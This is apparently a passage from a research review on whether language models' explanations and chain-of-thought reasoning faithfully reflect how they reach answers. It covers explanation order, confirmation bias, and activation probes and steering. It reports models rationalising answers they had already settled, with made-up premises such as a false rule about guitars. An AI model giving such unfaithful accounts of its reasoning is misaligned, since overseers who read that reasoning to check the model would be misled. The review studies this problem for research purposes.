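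An earlier version of the test counted only how often explanations mentioned words that had flipped the label, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input. With the correlation, a model scores well only if its explanations mention influential words more often than harmless ones. If four insertions have impacts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, a model that mentions only the first two gets a correlation of 0.99, while one that mentions only the first and third gets 0.12.

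The correlation also has a weakness, because few insertions matter (on ComVE, only 1.4% changed the label of Qwen2.5-72B). A long explanation that mentions many harmless words gets a low score even if it also mentions the influential ones. Siegel and colleagues therefore asked for explanations of five different lengths and added a score for how well mentions separate words that changed the label from words that didn't. Larger models did better on this score within each family, and more accurate models did better on all the scores.

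Writing the explanation first did not improve faithfulness and typically didn't improve accuracy. The explanations can be similar in either order, as in two examples from Qwen2.5-32B. With the label first, the model changed its answer from entailment to neutral when "children laugh" became "Cockney children laugh", and explained that the text doesn't mention where the children come from. With the explanation first, it made the same change when "boys playing" became "boys melodramatically playing", after writing that the text doesn't describe how they play.

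Siegel and colleagues suggest that the order of answer and explanation made no difference because these tasks don't require reasoning in advance. The result is also an average over datasets and prompts, so it could hide effects in particular cases. The test detects only adjectives and adverbs that the explanation repeats, so it misses synonyms, and it would count a word as mentioned even if the explanation called it irrelevant. Even so, the result is good evidence that putting the explanation first is not enough to make it more accurate about the model. The researchers add that a competent model may score well on commonsense tasks because the reason people find plausible is also the one that works.

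### The same question in both orders

The experiment by Liang and colleagues isolates the effect of order more strictly, because the only change was swapping the two JSON fields. It used two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives results for items in the image version of e-SNLI whose gold label is contradiction. The F1 score falls when a model misses contradictions or reports false ones.

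| | F1, explanation first | F1, answer first | Same label in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on both orders | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5% |
| LLaVA, no further training | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned on both orders | 83.5 | 86.4 | 92.4% |

Before fine-tuning, writing the explanation first raised Qwen's score by 27 points and lowered LLaVA's by 13. On entailment and neutral, the order changed Qwen's score by at most one point. After fine-tuning, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher on all three labels when they gave the answer first. Of the two GPT-2 models that Schuff and colleagues trained, the label-first one was also slightly more accurate. The 27-point gain comes from one label and one model that had not been fine-tuned, so we can't use it as a general estimate of the benefit of explaining first.

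Liang and colleagues report that, on hard questions that need outside knowledge, Qwen did better with the explanation first than with the answer first (80.0% against 75.7%). There were only 70 of these questions, so the difference is three answers. On the same questions, LLaVA got seven fewer right with the explanation first.

Before fine-tuning, explanation-first replies broke the required format more often, for example when Qwen replied that none of the options fitted. These errors would tend to lower explanation-first scores, so they don't explain Qwen's large gain on contradictions, but they may account for some of the disagreement between orders. Fine-tuning largely removed the formatting errors.

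### Agreement between orders is not faithfulness

Liang and colleagues treat agreement between a model's answer-first and explanation-first answers as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, moving it shouldn't change the answer much, and that large differences show the explanation isn't causally connected to the answer.

The opposite inference seems at least as reasonable. An explanation can affect the answer only if it comes first. The two orders will sometimes give different answers if it has an effect, but can agree every time if it has none. Qwen's low agreement on contradictions may therefore be a sign that its explanations influenced its answers, especially since the explanation-first answers were much better.

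High agreement can also come from a fixed bias. In one task, LLaVA matched a caption to one of two images. When the second image was correct, the model gave the same answer 98.7% of the time whether it answered or explained first, but was right only 0.8% of the time, because it almost always picked the first image. A faithful explanation would have had to mention the image's position.

Even when the answers agree, an explanation may not support them. Asked about the orange vehicles, Qwen answered "shuttle" in both orders, but in the explanation-first reply it gave that answer right after explaining that the vehicles were not "shuttles for passengers". In the answer-first order, the fine-tuned LLaVA answered "air traffic" and then described the vehicles as passenger shuttles.

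The rise in Qwen's agreement after fine-tuning is weak evidence of greater faithfulness for another reason. Each training example appeared in both orders, with the same gold answer $y^*$ and the same explanation $e^*$. With arrows for the order of generation, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(e^* \rightarrow y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \rightarrow e^* \mid x).$$

This directly rewards the model for giving the same answer in both orders, whether or not it uses the explanation. For the e-SNLI images, Qwen wrote the explanations with the gold label in the prompt, so they were themselves label-first text. The researchers then checked that a model given the explanation first would predict the correct label. This selected explanations that reveal the label, either by arguing well for it or by restating it.

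### Step-by-step reasoning as an explanation

A comparison of short explanations with longer reasoning seems to favour explaining before the answer. Hong and Roth (2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Each model answered one question and either explained its answer briefly afterwards or reasoned step by step beforehand (a chain of thought). GPT-5-mini then predicted the same model's answer to the other question, with and without the explanation.

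Brief explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 points, depending on the model. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points. A fixed template quoted the most influential sentence in the passage, chosen by measuring how changes to the passage affected the answer. This raised the share by 9.9 to 16.9 points, more than the models' own brief explanations did.

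The gap is large, but the prompts differed in more than order. One asked for a concise justification and the other for step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning could contain much more information. Much of that information was about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain remained when the reasoning came from a model other than the one being predicted.

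For example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already stated that the passage doesn't mention such an office. GPT-5-mini could infer from this that the model would decline to answer, without learning how it had decided anything. The remaining difference of about six points is better evidence that the reasoning contained information specific to Llama.

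### Rationalising before the answer

An explanation can come first and still justify an answer the model had already reached. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, the premise is that a blond man is playing a guitar and the hypothesis is that a bald man is. Before giving a label, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the explanation "Playing a guitar requires hair, so a bald man cannot play a guitar." It then gave contradiction a probability of 99.9%. The label is correct because a blond man has hair, but the rule about guitars is false. It resembles the made-up rules that label-first explainers generate to support a given label.

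Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how often a model's initial preference shapes what it writes. They first had Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and used the probability of each option, $P(A_i \mid Q)$, as an estimate of what the model believed. They measured the strength of that belief by normalised entropy,

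$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q) \log P(A_i \mid Q),$$

where $n$ is the number of options. It is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when it finds them all equally likely. The models then reasoned before answering. Four other language models read the reasoning and voted on which option it supported. This separates two possible effects of a belief, one on the reasoning and one on whether the final answer follows the reasoning.

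On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's reasoning was shorter when its initial belief was strong. The reasoning focused more on explaining the option it supported, gave fewer reasons against the others, and was more likely to support the original answer. Rationalisation could produce this pattern, but so could a model being confident because the question is easy. Cases where the model was confidently wrong at first help more to distinguish these explanations, and in those cases it usually stayed wrong after reasoning.

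Wan and colleagues then gave one model the reasoning of another. They chose questions where the reasoning was sufficient to support one option but the model reading it had initially preferred another. The table shows how often that model's answer followed the reasoning.

| Dataset | Reasoning from | Answer from | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
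| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

When the reasoning contradicted a model's strong belief, the model followed the reasoning about half the time or less. An answer can therefore depend on text that comes before it, but won't necessarily. The reasoning clearly mattered on maths problems, raising OLMo2's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, from 24.4% to 52.8%. On CommonsenseQA, however, Mistral's accuracy fell slightly, from 71.1% to 69.0%.

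There is also evidence from inside the network. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, just before they started to reason about yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

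$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in this direction. On two of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, a question that the model would eventually answer "yes" scored above one that it would answer "no" at least 98.8% of the time. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, the figure was between 68.8% and 87.8%.

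Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model was writing often flipped its answer. This is like swapping the label, but in a setting where the explanation comes first. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues continued the intervention through the whole reply, so it may have changed the reasoning and the answer separately. The intervention also rarely flipped answers in a model trained to reason at length. An early answer isn't always final. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though they had been almost perfectly predictable beforehand.

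### Models that reason before they reply

Many current models write a reasoning trace before the visible reply. If the trace settles the answer, even an explanation placed before the visible answer could be a justification of a conclusion the model had already reached. The results from Siegel and colleagues may therefore not carry over to these models. Mayne and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, but they combined the results for answer-first and explanation-first prompts.

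Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a small classifier to read the final answer from Qwen3-8B's activations while the model reasoned through multiple-choice exam questions with its thinking mode on. Relative to chance, the classifier identified the final answer much better than the option the model would mention next.

They warn, however, that an answer a classifier can read from the activations isn't necessarily one the model has decided on. On a synthetic puzzle, they examined Qwen3.5-4B, without thinking mode, just before its written reasoning named a wrong candidate. The classifier could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1%, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. The eventual answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it. Such classifiers may therefore detect what the model is about to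 write instead of what it has decided. The same problem could affect the results of Cox and colleagues if the activations before the reasoning already reflect its upcoming first sentence.

Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes, so the order of the answer and reasoning on the page is a poor guide to the order in which the model settles them. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that asking for the answer first lowers the accuracy of ordinary left-to-right models but not of diffusion models, because diffusion models tend to leave uncertain tokens, such as the answer, until later. But according to *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a diffusion model can also finalise its answer before it finishes the reasoning printed above it.
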